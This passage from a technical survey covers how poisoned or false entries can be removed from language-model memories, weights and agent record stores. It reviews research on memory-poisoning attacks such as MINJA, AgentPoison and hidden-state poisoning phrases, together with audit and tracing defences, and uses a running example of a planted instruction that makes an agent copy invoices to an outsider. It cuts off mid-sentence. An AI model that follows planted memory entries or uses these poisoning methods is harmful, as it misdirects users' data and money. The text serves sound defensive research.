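Some language models store their memories mixed together in a matrix attached to the model, in a hidden state that the model updates as it reads, or in the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). None of the five agent memories above works this way, but premise 5 would be much closer to the truth for an agent whose memory did.

### Larimar and the Kanerva Machine

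The Kanerva Machine of 2018 connects Kanerva's model to later work on language models. It treats the whole memory as an unknown quantity in a statistical model and writes an item by revising its estimate of that quantity. It also learns its addresses instead of drawing them at random. In 2021, Pham and colleagues replaced the statistical estimates with least-squares problems. In *Larimar* (2024), Das, Chaudhury and colleagues attached a memory of this kind to a language model.

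Larimar's encoder turns each fact into a list z of 768 numbers. The memory is a matrix M with 512 rows of 768 numbers, and an address w gives a weight to each row. Reading at w returns the weighted sum wM, which the language model uses to produce its answer. An SDM would write a fact by adding it to the rows. Larimar instead chooses M so that the read-outs for all the stored facts are as close as possible to the originals:

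minimise Σ ‖zᵢ − wᵢM‖²

Larimar doesn't have to solve this from the beginning for each new fact. It also keeps a matrix C, which records how the addresses of the stored facts overlap, and updates both:

C := C + α wᵀw

M := M + α C⁻¹wᵀ(z − wM)

Setting α = 1 writes a fact, and setting α = −1 removes one. The term z − wM is the difference between the fact and what the memory already returns at its address, so each write depends on earlier ones. Removal is still exact in principle, giving the least-squares solution for a memory that never held the fact, because C contains enough information to readjust the remaining facts.

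An investigator would need the fact's text and its original address. Larimar can recompute the address from the text if it derives addresses from a fixed reference matrix. If it derives them from the current memory, the address may have changed since the fact was written.

Das and colleagues filled the memory with facts from two standard test collections, CounterFact and ZsRE, and then had it forget one fact. The table shows how often the model still recalled that fact and how often it recalled the others.

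| Model, facts written | CounterFact, forgotten fact | CounterFact, other facts | ZsRE, forgotten fact | ZsRE, other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, 512 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 2% | 95% |
| 1.3B, 1,024 | 2% | 79% | 3% | 52% |
| 6B, 512 | 0% | 99.3% | 3% | 86% |
| 6B, 1,024 | 3% | 71% | 4% | 50% |

The experimenters also wrote the answer "unknown" in place of the forgotten fact, so the low recall doesn't show how much the subtraction alone reduced recall. For comparison, they gave Llama 2 13B twenty facts in its prompt along with examples of forgetting. It still recalled the facts it was supposed to forget in 75% of CounterFact cases and 68% of ZsRE cases.

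Overfilling probably caused most of the losses at 1,024 facts. A matrix with 512 rows can fit at most 512 independent facts exactly. In a separate test without forgetting, the larger model's accuracy on CounterFact was near 100% up to 512 facts and 82% at 1,024. Removing one fact from a memory within its capacity did little harm to the others, as Kanerva's model would predict for subtraction.

The memory can't remove facts stored in the language model's weights during training. Das and colleagues wrote "unknown" for about 300 such facts, then tried to extract each answer with rephrased questions, allowing 20 attempts. The attack succeeded for 17.6% of the facts, compared with 29% and 49% for two methods that edit the weights directly.

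Larimar is now mainly of historical interest, since its language models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, date from 2019 and 2021. Ramesh's 2026 support-vector memory has a similar aim but is built differently. Ramesh has also installed its gate in a pretrained Gemma model.

### Hidden states and the delta rule

Ordinary attention keeps a separate key and value for every token, so its storage grows with the text. Linear attention adds them all into one matrix S of fixed size. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) gives the write and the read as

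S := S + k vᵀ, output = Sᵀq

This is Kanerva's write operation with the key k in place of the pattern of activated locations. But the keys are dense, so each item spreads over the whole matrix instead of 445 of a million rows. Two items interfere in proportion to the similarity of their keys. As in the holographic memory that Fountzoulas tested, subtracting an item's original contribution removes it exactly.

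*SWGDN* (2026) points out a weakness of this rule, which is that repeated or conflicting items accumulate without correcting one another. Many newer designs therefore use the delta rule, which, like the error-correcting rule in Albus's model, first checks what the memory returns for the key. Jaber and Jaber (2026), in *Memoir*, write it as

M := M + β(v − Mk)kᵀ

where β sets the strength of the write. *Test-time regression* (2025) interprets the rule as rewriting the value attached to a key, and traces such "fast weights" to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1992.

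Unlike Larimar, the delta rule keeps no record of how stored items overlap. An invented example with two items shows the consequence. The memory starts as the pair of numbers (0, 0), and β is 1. An attacker first stores a false invoice preference with the key (1, 0) and the value 1. A true billing entry arrives later with a similar key, (0.6, 0.8), and the same value.

Writing the false entry changes the memory to (1, 0). At the true entry's key, the memory now returns 0.6, so the delta rule adds only the missing 0.4 times that key. The investigator then tries to remove the false entry.

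| State of the memory | Contents | Read-out for the true entry |
|---|---|---|
| Both entries written | (1.24, 0.32) | 1.0 |
| False entry's original write subtracted | (0.24, 0.32) | 0.4 |
| False entry never written | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 |

As under Albus's rule, the investigator knows the false entry exactly and still damages the true one.

A better correction in this example is to subtract the false entry's updated trace, because writing the true entry also changed that trace from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48). The subtraction gives (0.6, 0.8), the correct result. An investigator who has recorded all the later updates can calculate the updated trace.

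Even this correction fails if the false entry changed the later inputs. In a model with many layers, each layer computes its keys and values from the output of the layers below, which may already reflect the false entry. Suppose the model reads the false preference and, as a result, stores the later entry with a value of 0.5 instead of 1. Subtracting the updated trace then leaves (0.3, 0.4), and the read-out is 0.5. To correct the remaining error, the investigator would have to know what the model would have stored without the false entry.

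### Removing a known record from a working model

*Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (Ramesh, 2026) derives the general condition: the updated trace gives the exact correction only if all the changes the record caused in later updates cancel out. The experiments show how far these changes are from cancelling out in practice.

The main test used Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion parameters. Twenty of its layers have a delta-rule memory that also decays over time, and seven use a form of attention that keeps separate entries for tokens. Ramesh ran the model on synthetic patient records with and without one target record, then saved the difference between the two hidden states just after that record. After 4,096 more tokens, Ramesh tried to remove the record in several ways. The table gives the median difference that remained, relative to the size of a state that had never held the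 record.

| Correction | Remaining difference |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| Subtract the saved difference unchanged | 27.5% |
| Scale it for decay, then subtract | 6.0% |
| Carry it through every later update, then subtract | 4.4% |
| Return to a saved state from before the record and process the later text again | 0 |

Subtracting the saved difference unchanged was much worse than doing nothing, and even the most careful subtraction barely helped. When Ramesh held the later inputs fixed to check the arithmetic, the carried-forward difference matched to within a few parts in a million. The failure therefore came from the record's influence on how the model processed later text.

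This shows that removal can fail, but not that recall of unrelated records suffers. In a further test, Ramesh asked about three other records in each of 40 conversations, and the model answered all 120 questions correctly after every correction. However, those records all came before the target, so the test does not show what happens to entries written after a poisoned one.

The test also measured how well each method hid the deleted record:

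- When Ramesh told the model to forget the record, it still gave the exact answer in 33 of 40 conversations.
- Hiding the record from the attention layers reduced this to zero. But someone who already suspected the answer and could see the model's probability scores could still detect the record better than chance, with a score of 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
- Hiding the record and also subtracting the carried-forward difference lowered that score to 0.52.
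- Replaying the later text from a saved state lowered it to exactly 0.5.

The hidden state can therefore have a large mismatch even when very little trace of the record itself is detectable. In two models without attention layers, Mamba-2 and RWKV-7, the same subtraction made the secret less likely than if the model had never read it.

Replay works in any of these memories, provided someone has kept a state from before the poisoning and the text that followed. The time it takes depends on the length of that text. In a conversation with 128 records, replay took up to 6.7 seconds, about as long as rebuilding the whole state. Replay leaves the later text unchanged, so any message that repeats the false entry writes it to memory again.

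Newer designs make subtraction harder still. The delta rule amounts to one training step that reduces the memory's error on the current item. *Titans* (2025) extends this idea to a memory that is a small neural network and learns while the model is in use. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) places its update in the same family. Ramesh's condition covers only updates that are linear in the old state, so a saved difference cannot be carried forward as simply in a memory with several nonlinear layers.

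It is less clear how well such memories retain new facts. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reimplemented the design and found that updating the memory while keeping the rest of the model fixed did not produce meaningful learning.

More writing can also slow learning when keys interfere. Jaber and Jaber trained small models to recall values stored under similar keys. After 240 training steps, recall was 52% in a version that wrote to memory during each step of its internal reasoning and 66% in one that wrote only between passes. After 960 steps, both reached 100%. The first version made about seven times as many writes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of when it wrote from the effect of how often.

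### Facts written into model weights

A developer can also store new facts by training the model on them. These facts then share weights with everything else the model has learned, and the damage can be severe.

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to finetune models with 1.3 billion parameters. Full finetuning adjusts all the weights. LoRA, a low-rank method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Sparse memory finetuning needs a model with a memory layer, here a table of a million slots. The model reads only a few of these slots for each token.

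For each batch of training text, the sparse method updates only the 500 slots that best combine heavy use by the batch with rare use by ordinary text. The researchers taught each model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, using paraphrases of each fact. They tested the models on NaturalQuestions, a set of general questions unrelated to the training.

| Method | Fall in NaturalQuestions score |
|---|---|
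| Full finetuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory finetuning | 11% |

The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the others. It forgot less partly because of how it chose which slots to update. When the researchers updated the same number of slots but chose them only by how often the batch used them, the model forgot more, because some of those slots also served general purposes. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to pretrained models and again found little forgetting, while full finetuning severely damaged performance on reasoning tasks.

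In both the memory layer and an SDM, writing to fewer shared locations causes less interference. Lin and colleagues found that a question and all the paraphrases of its fact typically had 100 to 500 of the layer's million slots in common, a range that includes the 445 locations per item in Kanerva's sample memory. But the layer's slots also hold what the model learned in its original training, and new facts enter through training steps that depend on the current weights.

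The researchers could identify many of these slots from the training text, without seeing the question. An investigator who had the text of a poisoned fact might be able to find where it is stored. Training as few as 25 slots was enough for the model to answer some questions. Lin and colleagues didn't try to remove a fact, so it is unknown whether resetting those slots would erase the fact or what else would be lost.

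### Repeated edits

Knowledge editing changes selected weights so that a model gives a new answer to a particular question. A single edit can work well, but many in succession often damage the model. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links this damage to the directions in which a weight matrix amplifies its inputs most. A model's general abilities depend heavily on these directions, and repeated edits gradually disrupt them. Protecting them preserved much of the model's ability in tests with up to 20,000 edits.

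In a language model, an edit can damage many abilities at once if it changes a direction they all depend on. Kanerva's formulas for random data have no equivalent of such a direction, because all items become noisier at about the same rate.

How soon the trouble begins depends on the method and the test:

- *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tested its own editing method on Llama-3.1-8B. The overall score was 67.3% after 20 consecutive edits and 59.2% after 40.
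- *HiEdit* (2026) gives examples from Llama-3-8B after 2,000 to 20,000 edits. Several older methods produced garbled output or lost edits, especially early ones, while a method that chose different layers for different facts kept working.
- *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) introduced new facts through stories and reasoning questions. Over five batches of edits, earlier facts faded only modestly, and scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, did not fall.

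These results don't support a general rule that adding facts to shared weights ruins the other facts stored there. They also measure damage from adding facts, while premise 4 is about damage from removing them.

### Unlearned facts that return

Unlearning in language models, which differs from the procedure of the same name for Hopfield networks, usually means further training intended to remove particular content. If this training worked like subtraction in an SDM, nothing of that content would remain for later training to revive.

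*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that models tend to recover unlearned content after training on harmless data that doesn't include it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes that unlearning may lower the probability of the unwanted answers while leaving the underlying structure in place, and that training on a related subject can strengthen that structure again. If so, training a poisoned model on harmless text about billing could revive a false billing preference that had been unlearned.

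Training a model again on the content it has forgotten is a harsher test of unlearning. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models that had unlearned facts by three common methods quickly recovered them under this training. The paper's own method resisted recovery better, but not as well as retraining without the facts.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the weakness to which components of a model's internal representations unlearning changes. Further training easily reverses changes to the dominant components, but reverses changes to minor ones less easily. Unlearning that targeted the minor components substantially reduced recovery of the unlearned information.

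A fact's return doesn't always prove that a trace of it remained. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) studied models that represent a knowledge graph as lists of numbers. Even a model retrained without the forgotten facts recovered some of them after the same further training as the unlearned model, perhaps because related facts made them predictable. A fair test therefore compares the unlearned model with a retrained one.

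*AI Engram* (2026) comes closer to Kanerva's subtraction. It divides a weight matrix W into one part per concept and removes a concept by subtracting its part:

Wᵢ = W Σᵢ (Σ₁ + … + Σₙ)⁺

Here Σᵢ describes how the inputs for concept i vary, and ⁺ marks a generalised inverse. The parts can be computed once and subtracted in any combination, but subtracting one concept also damages others that overlap with it. If two concepts use the same input direction equally, subtracting one halves the matrix's response in that direction for the other. This is a calculation from the formula, not a published result. The method also needs examples of the concept, so it can't find an unknown one.

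### Direct attacks and untested predictions

Researchers have attacked memories of this kind directly, but mostly to destroy information or weaken safeguards. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, found short phrases that make a model lose much of what it has read. They placed these phrases after scientific abstracts in the prompt, then asked questions about the abstracts. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score of Mamba-2.8b fell from 0.24 to an average of 0.09. SmolLM3, a transformer of similar size, stayed close to 1. Stronger versions of the attack also made Jamba, a much larger model that combines the Mamba and transformer designs, fail the test.

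Mamba multiplies its old state by a decay factor at each step, so a new input can weaken everything stored before it. This decay, rather than overlap between particular items, makes the attack possible. An SDM would not lose information this way, because a repeated item leaves most unrelated ones untouched.

*CLASP* (2026) describes a detector for such phrases. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, was 99.3% for whole documents and averaged 91.6% for phrases with an unfamiliar structure. The detector examines text as the model reads it and does not locate entries already stored.

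*Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that when a chat service trains part of a model on each user message, a user can weaken the model's safeguards for the rest of the session.

No published experiment appears to have planted a false fact in one of these memories as an attacker would, and then tried to locate and remove it. Several of Kanerva's predictions therefore remain untested here:

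- **Listing unknown items.** Peeling should work on a lightly loaded memory. Linear attention has no direct counterpart, because its dense keys leave no place that holds a single item.
- **Abrupt takeover.** A few repeated writes of a false entry should suddenly flip a similar true one. The delta rule may behave differently, because repeating an item adds less each time.
- **Local damage.** Erasing the places that hold a false entry should harm other items in proportion to their overlap with it.
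- **Hidden triggers.** An entry that responds only to a rare query should survive an audit made up of ordinary requests.

Sparse memory layers would be a suitable place to test the prediction about local damage. Experimenters could plant a false fact, reset the slots that its text activates, and measure how recall of other planted facts changes with the number of slots they share with the false one.

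## Tracing harmful behaviour to stored records

Every entry in a record store is readable, so localisation there means deciding which entry caused the harm, and this may not be possible from the text alone. In the example used here, an instruction to copy invoices to an outside address is false, but another firm might send such copies to its accountant.

*The Misattribution Gap* (2026) examined 64 failures caused by a planted memory that read like legitimate company policy. An automatic method that searched the session logs for the cause attributed every failure to the model. A company that trusted this result would retrain the model and leave the planted memory in place.

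Scanning the entries for suspicious content doesn't help much either. In a recovery test in *memorywire* (2026), a set of content detectors scored 0.036 on a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and a perfect clean-up scores 1. The detectors check for injected instructions and leaked secrets, but not for plausible false statements.

An investigator can test what each entry in a record store does by leaving it out and running the agent again. In a sparse distributed memory, the investigator would have to search the counters for suspect content and subtract it.

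### Leave-one-out replay

Suppose the agent has sent an invoice to the wrong address. The investigator reconstructs the request and the entries that the search returned, removes one entry, repeats the request and measures how much the harm falls. Doing this for each entry in turn is leave-one-out replay:

score of entry i = harm with all entries − harm without entry i

If one of five retrieved entries is false and harm is scored as either 1 or 0, the false entry scores 1 and the others score 0. When Gao and colleagues removed the known poisoned record from the search results, harmful behaviour fell below 3%, which suggests that the test works when a single record is responsible.

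Now suppose the attacker has planted two entries, A and B, in different words, and either is enough to misdirect the invoice.

| Entries in the prompt | Harm |
|---|---|
| A, B and three legitimate entries | 1 |
| B and the legitimate entries | 1 |
| A and the legitimate entries | 1 |
| The legitimate entries only | 0 |

If harmful records A and B can each produce the behaviour without the other, removing only one of them changes nothing. Both score zero, just like the legitimate entries, so a test that removes one record at a time misses them. *MeClear* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same happens with any group of two or more harmful records that can stand in for one another.

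By contrast, when an attack needs several harmless-looking fragments, removing any one of them makes it fail, so each fragment gets the full score. Leave-one-out replay therefore works well for tracing such attacks, but poorly when an attacker repeats the same lie.

If the software searches the store again each time the investigator removes an entry, the next-best record takes the empty place, and that record may be another copy of the false entry. Replaying the original search results without the removed entry avoids this.

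### Testing groups of records

Removing A and B together lowers the harm from 1 to 0, so testing pairs would find them. There are 10 pairs to test among five retrieved entries and 190 among 20. But testing pairs would fail if there were three copies of the false entry, and testing every possible group takes 32 runs for five entries and more than a million for 20.

MeClear reduces the computation by sampling random orderings of the retrieved records. For each ordering, it adds the records to an empty prompt one at a time and assigns each record the change it causes. It assigns the whole effect to A in the half of all orderings where A comes before B, and to B in the other half, so each gets half when averaged over many orderings. This average is the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result among contributors.

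The method then removes the most harmful records one after another and reruns the request each time. It chooses the smallest set of removals that gives the best result, provided the answer is correct. It hides these records only for the current request and leaves the store unchanged, since a record that harms one answer may be needed for another.

Yang and colleagues tested this on long conversations stored in Mem0, with five records retrieved per question. In 285 cases they injected two faulty records, each enough on its own to make the answer wrong. Leave-one-out replay found 12.3% of the faulty records and restored the correct answer in 6.3% of cases. MeClear, with 16 sampled orderings, found 83.2% of the records and restored the answer in 68.4% of cases. When only one record was faulty, the two methods restored about the same share of answers, 87.2% and 89.6%.

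Across all fault types, MeClear also selected an average of 0.6 legitimate records per case. The faults were conflicting or mistaken statements rather than an attacker's work, and the evaluation depended on knowing the correct answer.

Ordinary usage logs can't replace these experiments. *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) proves that if an agent retrieves the same number of memories every time, the recorded outcomes do not determine how much each memory contributed. For example, if contributions are additive and every search returns five memories, raising each memory's value by 1 and lowering the agent's baseline by 5 leaves the predicted outcomes unchanged.

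### MemAudit

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines leave-one-out replay with a second kind of evidence that doesn't depend on removing anything. It starts from a set of harmful events and gives each record two scores.

A record's causal score is the sum of its leave-one-out scores over all events. Summing may partly compensate for redundancy, because a record that another one masks in one event may act alone in another event.

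The contradiction score comes from a graph of the whole store, in which links join records with similar meanings. A language model trained to recognise contradictions examines the linked pairs. For each record i, the audit then computes

contradiction score = Σ w(i, j) × sim(i, j)

where the sum runs over its neighbours j, w measures how strongly the two records conflict, and sim measures how similar they are. A false billing preference would score highly if it contradicted several true entries about billing.

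The audit puts both scores on a common scale, then ranks the records by 0.6 times the causal score plus 0.4 times the contradiction score. It examines all the events before removing the top-ranked records, so that deletions can't affect the scores.

Tan and colleagues tested the audit against MINJA, an attack that plants entries through ordinary queries, without direct access to the store. In the question-answering task, the planted entries prompted the agent to shift the letter of its multiple-choice answer whenever the question contained the word "food". In the shopping task, they steered requests for a toothbrush towards a particular product, and the attack counted as successful only if the agent bought it. Poisoned entries made up 20% of the store in the first task and 15% in the second. The table shows the attack's success rate before the audit and after entries were removed based on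 one or both scores.

| Task and model | Before | Causal score only | Contradiction score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70% | 32% | 46% | 0% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 34% | 32% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70% | 28% | 49% | 10% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3% | 48.3% | 47.2% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 46.1% | 45.0% | 0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80% | 45.6% | 50.0% | 0% |

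Neither score was enough by itself, but together they stopped the attack almost completely. The choice of which records to delete clearly mattered. When Tan and colleagues deleted the same number of records at random, by how often searches returned them, or by how much they contradicted their nearest neighbours, the attack still succeeded 49–87% of the time.

The result is sensitive to how the audit weights the two scores. For GPT-4o on the question task, the attack success rate after removal was 34% when the causal score had a weight of 0.4, 0% at 0.6 and 29% at 0.8. Tan and colleagues compared these weights on the same tasks as the main results, so there is little reason to expect 0.6 to be best for a different attack or store.

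### What the audit needs to know

MemAudit can start only after someone has noticed the harm, and the investigator must be able to replay the event. An entry whose trigger has not yet appeared would get no causal score.

The audit doesn't require knowing which records are poisoned, but in these tests it did require a precise description of the harm. The harm score for the question task was 1 only if the question contained the trigger word and the answer was one of the attacker's shifted letters. For the shopping task, it was 1 only if the agent bought the attacker's product after a request for a toothbrush. The owner of the invoicing agent could write a similar test after spotting the strange address. A test would be harder to write for an entry that merely made the agent favour one supplier.

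Tan and colleagues call the poisoning sparse in the cases where the audit works, but one record in ten was poisoned in those cases, and often one in five. A single false preference among 500 entries would be 0.2%. It might be easier to find by replay, because nothing would mask it. But an audit that removed a fixed share of the store would delete almost entirely legitimate entries.

The paper does not separately measure how well the agent recalls unrelated facts after the removal, so its figures would not show damage to other entries in the store. On the question task, a lower attack success rate means more correct answers, but only to the questions under attack. *MemSecBench* (2026), a benchmark that follows poisoned memories from storage to repair, found that preserving legitimate memories was a bigger obstacle to successful repair than removing the poisoned ones.

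### Failure at a quarter of the store

When Tan and colleagues increased the share of poisoned entries, the audit suddenly stopped working. The table gives the attack's success rate after removal.

| Task | Poisoned share of the store | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Questions | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Questions | 25% | 60% | 40% | 70% |
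| Questions | 50% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Shopping | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shopping | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Shopping | 24% | 86.7% | 80% | 86.7% |
| Shopping | 63% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |

These figures show 0% for DeepSeek on the question task at 20% contamination, but the main results show 10%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It also reports only one pre-audit success rate for each model and task, regardless of contamination level, so it is unclear whether the audit still prevented some attacks at the higher levels.

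The audit's abrupt failure at a certain level of poisoning only superficially resembles the capacity limit of Kanerva's SDM. That limit depends on the total number of items stored, true or false, so adding legitimate items brings an SDM closer to it. In a record store, adding legitimate items lowers the poisoned share and should make this audit easier. An overloaded SDM also returns corrupted items, whereas every record in the audited stores remained readable and the audit failed to identify which were poisoned.

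Tan and colleagues attribute the threshold to poisoned records supporting one another. When there are enough of them, leave-one-out replay works poorly, because removing one record has little effect while others produce the same behaviour. The contradiction score also becomes less effective, because the poisoned records agree with one another and begin to look like a normal part of the store. The nearest parallel in an SDM is an attacker who repeatedly writes a false item until it outweighs a similar true one.

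This explanation is plausible, but it does not obviously account for such a sharp change. If a search returned five records at random, at least two would be poisoned 8% of the time at 10% contamination, 26% at 20% and 37% at 25%. These figures are calculations, not published results, and a real search would return more poisoned records when the trigger is present. Even so, redundancy should increase gradually as contamination rises.

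The cut-off for removal could also have played a part. The paper suggests, as an example, flagging records as anomalies if their contradiction score is more than two standard deviations above the mean. In any set of scores, no more than 20% can be that high. If Tan and colleagues used this cut-off to decide what to remove, it could not have caught all the poisoned entries when they made up 24% or 25% of the records, whatever their content. The paper doesn't state how many records the audit removed, so this is a conjecture.

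An experiment could separate some of these explanations by keeping the poisoned entries fixed and adding legitimate ones. For the question task, Tan and colleagues instead added poisoned entries to a fixed set of legitimate ones, which raised both the number and the share of poisoned entries.

### Looking for poison before it acts

DREAM, the method introduced in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, does not wait for harm. It examines the embeddings of all the records at intervals, on the assumption that poisoned ones respond abnormally to small disturbances. It adds random noise to each embedding and gives the record a stability score:

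R = s + sigmoid((s − c)/0.05) + exp(2(s − 1))

Here s is the noisy embedding's similarity to the original, and c is its similarity to the average of the whole store. The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A record is suspicious if its score is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the mean.

DREAM reduces the weight of suspicious records over repeated rounds instead of deleting them. The weight is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a record's similarity to a request during retrieval. It falls faster for records that have looked suspicious before and more slowly for those that have contributed to successful tasks. With the settings for medical records, a record with maximum suspicion and no history of success keeps about 1% of its weight after one round. It then rarely appears in search results, but an investigator can still read and restore it.

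The researchers tested DREAM against MINJA and against AgentPoison, which plants records triggered by an optimised phrase. Two tasks used questions about hospital databases (eICU and MIMIC-III), and the third, StrategyQA, used general reasoning questions. The table shows the results with GPT-5.4-mini and the main retrieval model.

| Attack and task | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, DREAM | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, DREAM |
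|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, eICU | 100% | 2.1% | 70.8% | 85.0% |
| AgentPoison, MIMIC-III | 100% | 0% | 54.6% | 62.3% |
| AgentPoison, StrategyQA | 60% | 0% | 26.2% | 61.2% |
| MINJA, eICU | 90.7% | 1.6% | 69.5% | 77.0% |
| MINJA, MIMIC-III | 63.4% | 0% | 44.2% | 49.1% |
| MINJA, StrategyQA | 90.8% | 12.0% | 28.5% | 58.4% |

Accuracy on benign tasks rose in every case compared with a poisoned agent that had no defence. This does not show whether an agent using DREAM is less accurate than one whose memory was never poisoned.

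It is less clear why the method works. The last term of the stability score depends only on s, so it adds no independent evidence. Adding random noise in hundreds of dimensions rotates all embeddings of the same length by nearly the same angle, whatever the text says. By this calculation, the score mostly reflects an embedding's length and its distance from the average of the store. These properties may have distinguished the poisoned records in the experiments, but a false billing preference in ordinary wording need not differ from a true one in either property.

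Legitimate records can also lose weight. If the scores in a clean store follow a normal distribution, about 21% of them fall below the cut-off in each round. Suspicion halves each time a record passes, which limits the effect of a single bad result. But under the published rules, a record regains weight only if it is stable and its usefulness is above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The records retrieved for a successful task split the credit, so at most one can earn more than 0.5 from that task. The paper's plots nevertheless show legitimate records keeping nearly all their weight.

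The same credit could protect a poisoned entry. If the agent sends the invoices correctly and also copies them to the attacker, it may record the task as a success.

Performance varied widely with the settings and the retrieval model. On eICU, AgentPoison succeeded in 2.1% of cases with a base decay rate of 0.6, 98.9% with 0.7 or 0.8, and 0.5% with 0.9. With a different retrieval model on StrategyQA, DREAM reduced GPT-5.4-mini's attack success from 88.8% to 2.0% but raised accuracy only from 34.4% to 36.5%. A simple text classifier did better on both measures in the same test, with 1.5% attack success and 50.5% accuracy. The paper acknowledges that an attacker who knew how the probe worked could try to design records that pass it.

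### Tracing poisoned documents

Retrieval-augmented generation systems, which answer questions using passages from a large document collection, have the same problem on a bigger scale. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGOrigin, a method that starts from a question and the wrong answer a user has reported. It tests each document alone instead of removing it from a group, which avoids the redundancy problem.

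To narrow the search, RAGOrigin ranks the whole collection by similarity to the question and divides the ranking into blocks of five documents. It has the language model answer the question from each block in turn, and stops once half of the blocks tried do not produce the wrong answer. This usually leaves a few dozen documents. RAGOrigin then gives each one a score that combines three measures: its similarity to the question, how well a language model can predict the question from it, and how well the model can predict the wrong answer from the document and the question. A clustering algorithm splits the documents into two groups by score, and the higher-scoring group is the suspected poison.

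Zhang and colleagues planted five poisoned texts for each question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The system retrieved five texts per question, so every text it added to the prompt could be poisoned. Across nine attacks, RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of the legitimate texts it examined and missed no more than about 1% of the poisoned ones. After the flagged texts were removed, the attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time. Tracing one wrong answer took about two seconds on a server with eight graphics processors.

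Methods that vary the contents of the prompt did much worse on one of these collections. AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out replay, missed 33–52% of the poisoned texts. ContextCite, which estimates contributions by leaving out random parts of the prompt, missed 24–36%. RAGForensics, an earlier tracing method, uses a language model to judge which texts are poisoned. It found nearly all of them in five of the attacks but missed 61–80% in the other four, where instructions inside the poisoned texts misled the model.

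RAGOrigin needs the wrong answer to start from. The method in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) searches the documents for the attacker's intended answer before anyone has questioned an output.

A correctly identified record can still be hard to remove cleanly if it also contains something true. The false invoice instruction might be one clause in a note that correctly records the firm's billing date. In the *memorywire* test, none of the automatic methods that spared the rest of the store could remove instructions embedded in otherwise legitimate entries. Deleting such an entry also deletes the true fact, so the recovery tool sets the entry aside for a person to review. This problem would arise even if records shared no storage places.

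Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, try to avoid this damage by tracing a wrong answer to the exact words responsible. Their system logs the passages used for each answer. When someone reports an error, it masks suspicious text in those passages and runs the model again. If the error disappears, the masked words are the likely cause, and an editor could delete them and keep the rest of the note.

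## Why deleting a poisoned record may not end its influence

Once an audit finds the false invoice preference, someone can delete it with a single command. By then the agent may have been using it for weeks. Each time the agent copies invoices to the outside address, it may also log the task, update a summary or save a procedure. These derived records repeat the false instruction in different words. A record store, unlike an SDM, keeps an entry in one place, but the agent's own work can spread the entry's content to other records.

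### What survives in a small example

Suppose the agent has made three records from the false preference. The arrows show which record it used to make which.

```
outsider's email --> false preference --> invoice log --> invoicing procedure
                             |
                             +----------> billing summary

^
owner's message  --> billing date ---------------+
```

The table shows what happens if someone deletes only the false preference.

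| Record | Made from | Remains after the deletion? | Contains the outside address? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False preference | Outsider's email | No | Yes |
| Billing date | Owner's message | Yes | No |
| Invoice log | False preference | Yes | Yes |
| Invoicing procedure | Invoice log | Yes | Yes |
| Billing summary | False preference and billing date | Yes | Yes |

Three records with the outside address remain, and any of them could misdirect the next invoice. Together they form the dependency closure of the false preference, which is the set of all records reachable by following the arrows from it.

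An investigator can follow the arrows only if the system recorded them. Otherwise, the investigator has to search the store for the address or test each record by replay, as MemAudit does. Replay can miss derived records that can substitute for one another.

### One poisoned observation in five memory systems

Yang and colleagues measured this kind of spread with *MemoryDojo*, the benchmark that includes the invoice example. It has 155 trajectories. In each, an agent completes 3 to 60 tasks in separate sessions, with a memory that persists across them. In 93 trajectories, all the tasks belong to one domain (office work, travel, banking or Slack messages). Another 31 mix the domains, and the remaining 31 begin with a long history of ordinary conversations, followed by mixed tasks.

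Each session starts with a fresh context window and whatever the memory system retrieves. After the session, the memory system processes the request, the tool calls and their results, and the agent's answer. The benchmark excludes retrieved memories from this material, so the system can't spread an old entry just by copying it back into the store.

The attacker adds text to a single tool result, usually in the first session, and then does nothing more. The attacker might want the agent to transfer $10 to a certain account or recommend a certain hotel. In a stronger version of the attack, a second language model rewrote the text over several rounds, using a description of the memory system and feedback from separate practice tasks. The table shows results for this stronger version on the single-domain trajectories, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent. Memora, the one system not described earlier,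 stores extracted facts with links to the original sessions.

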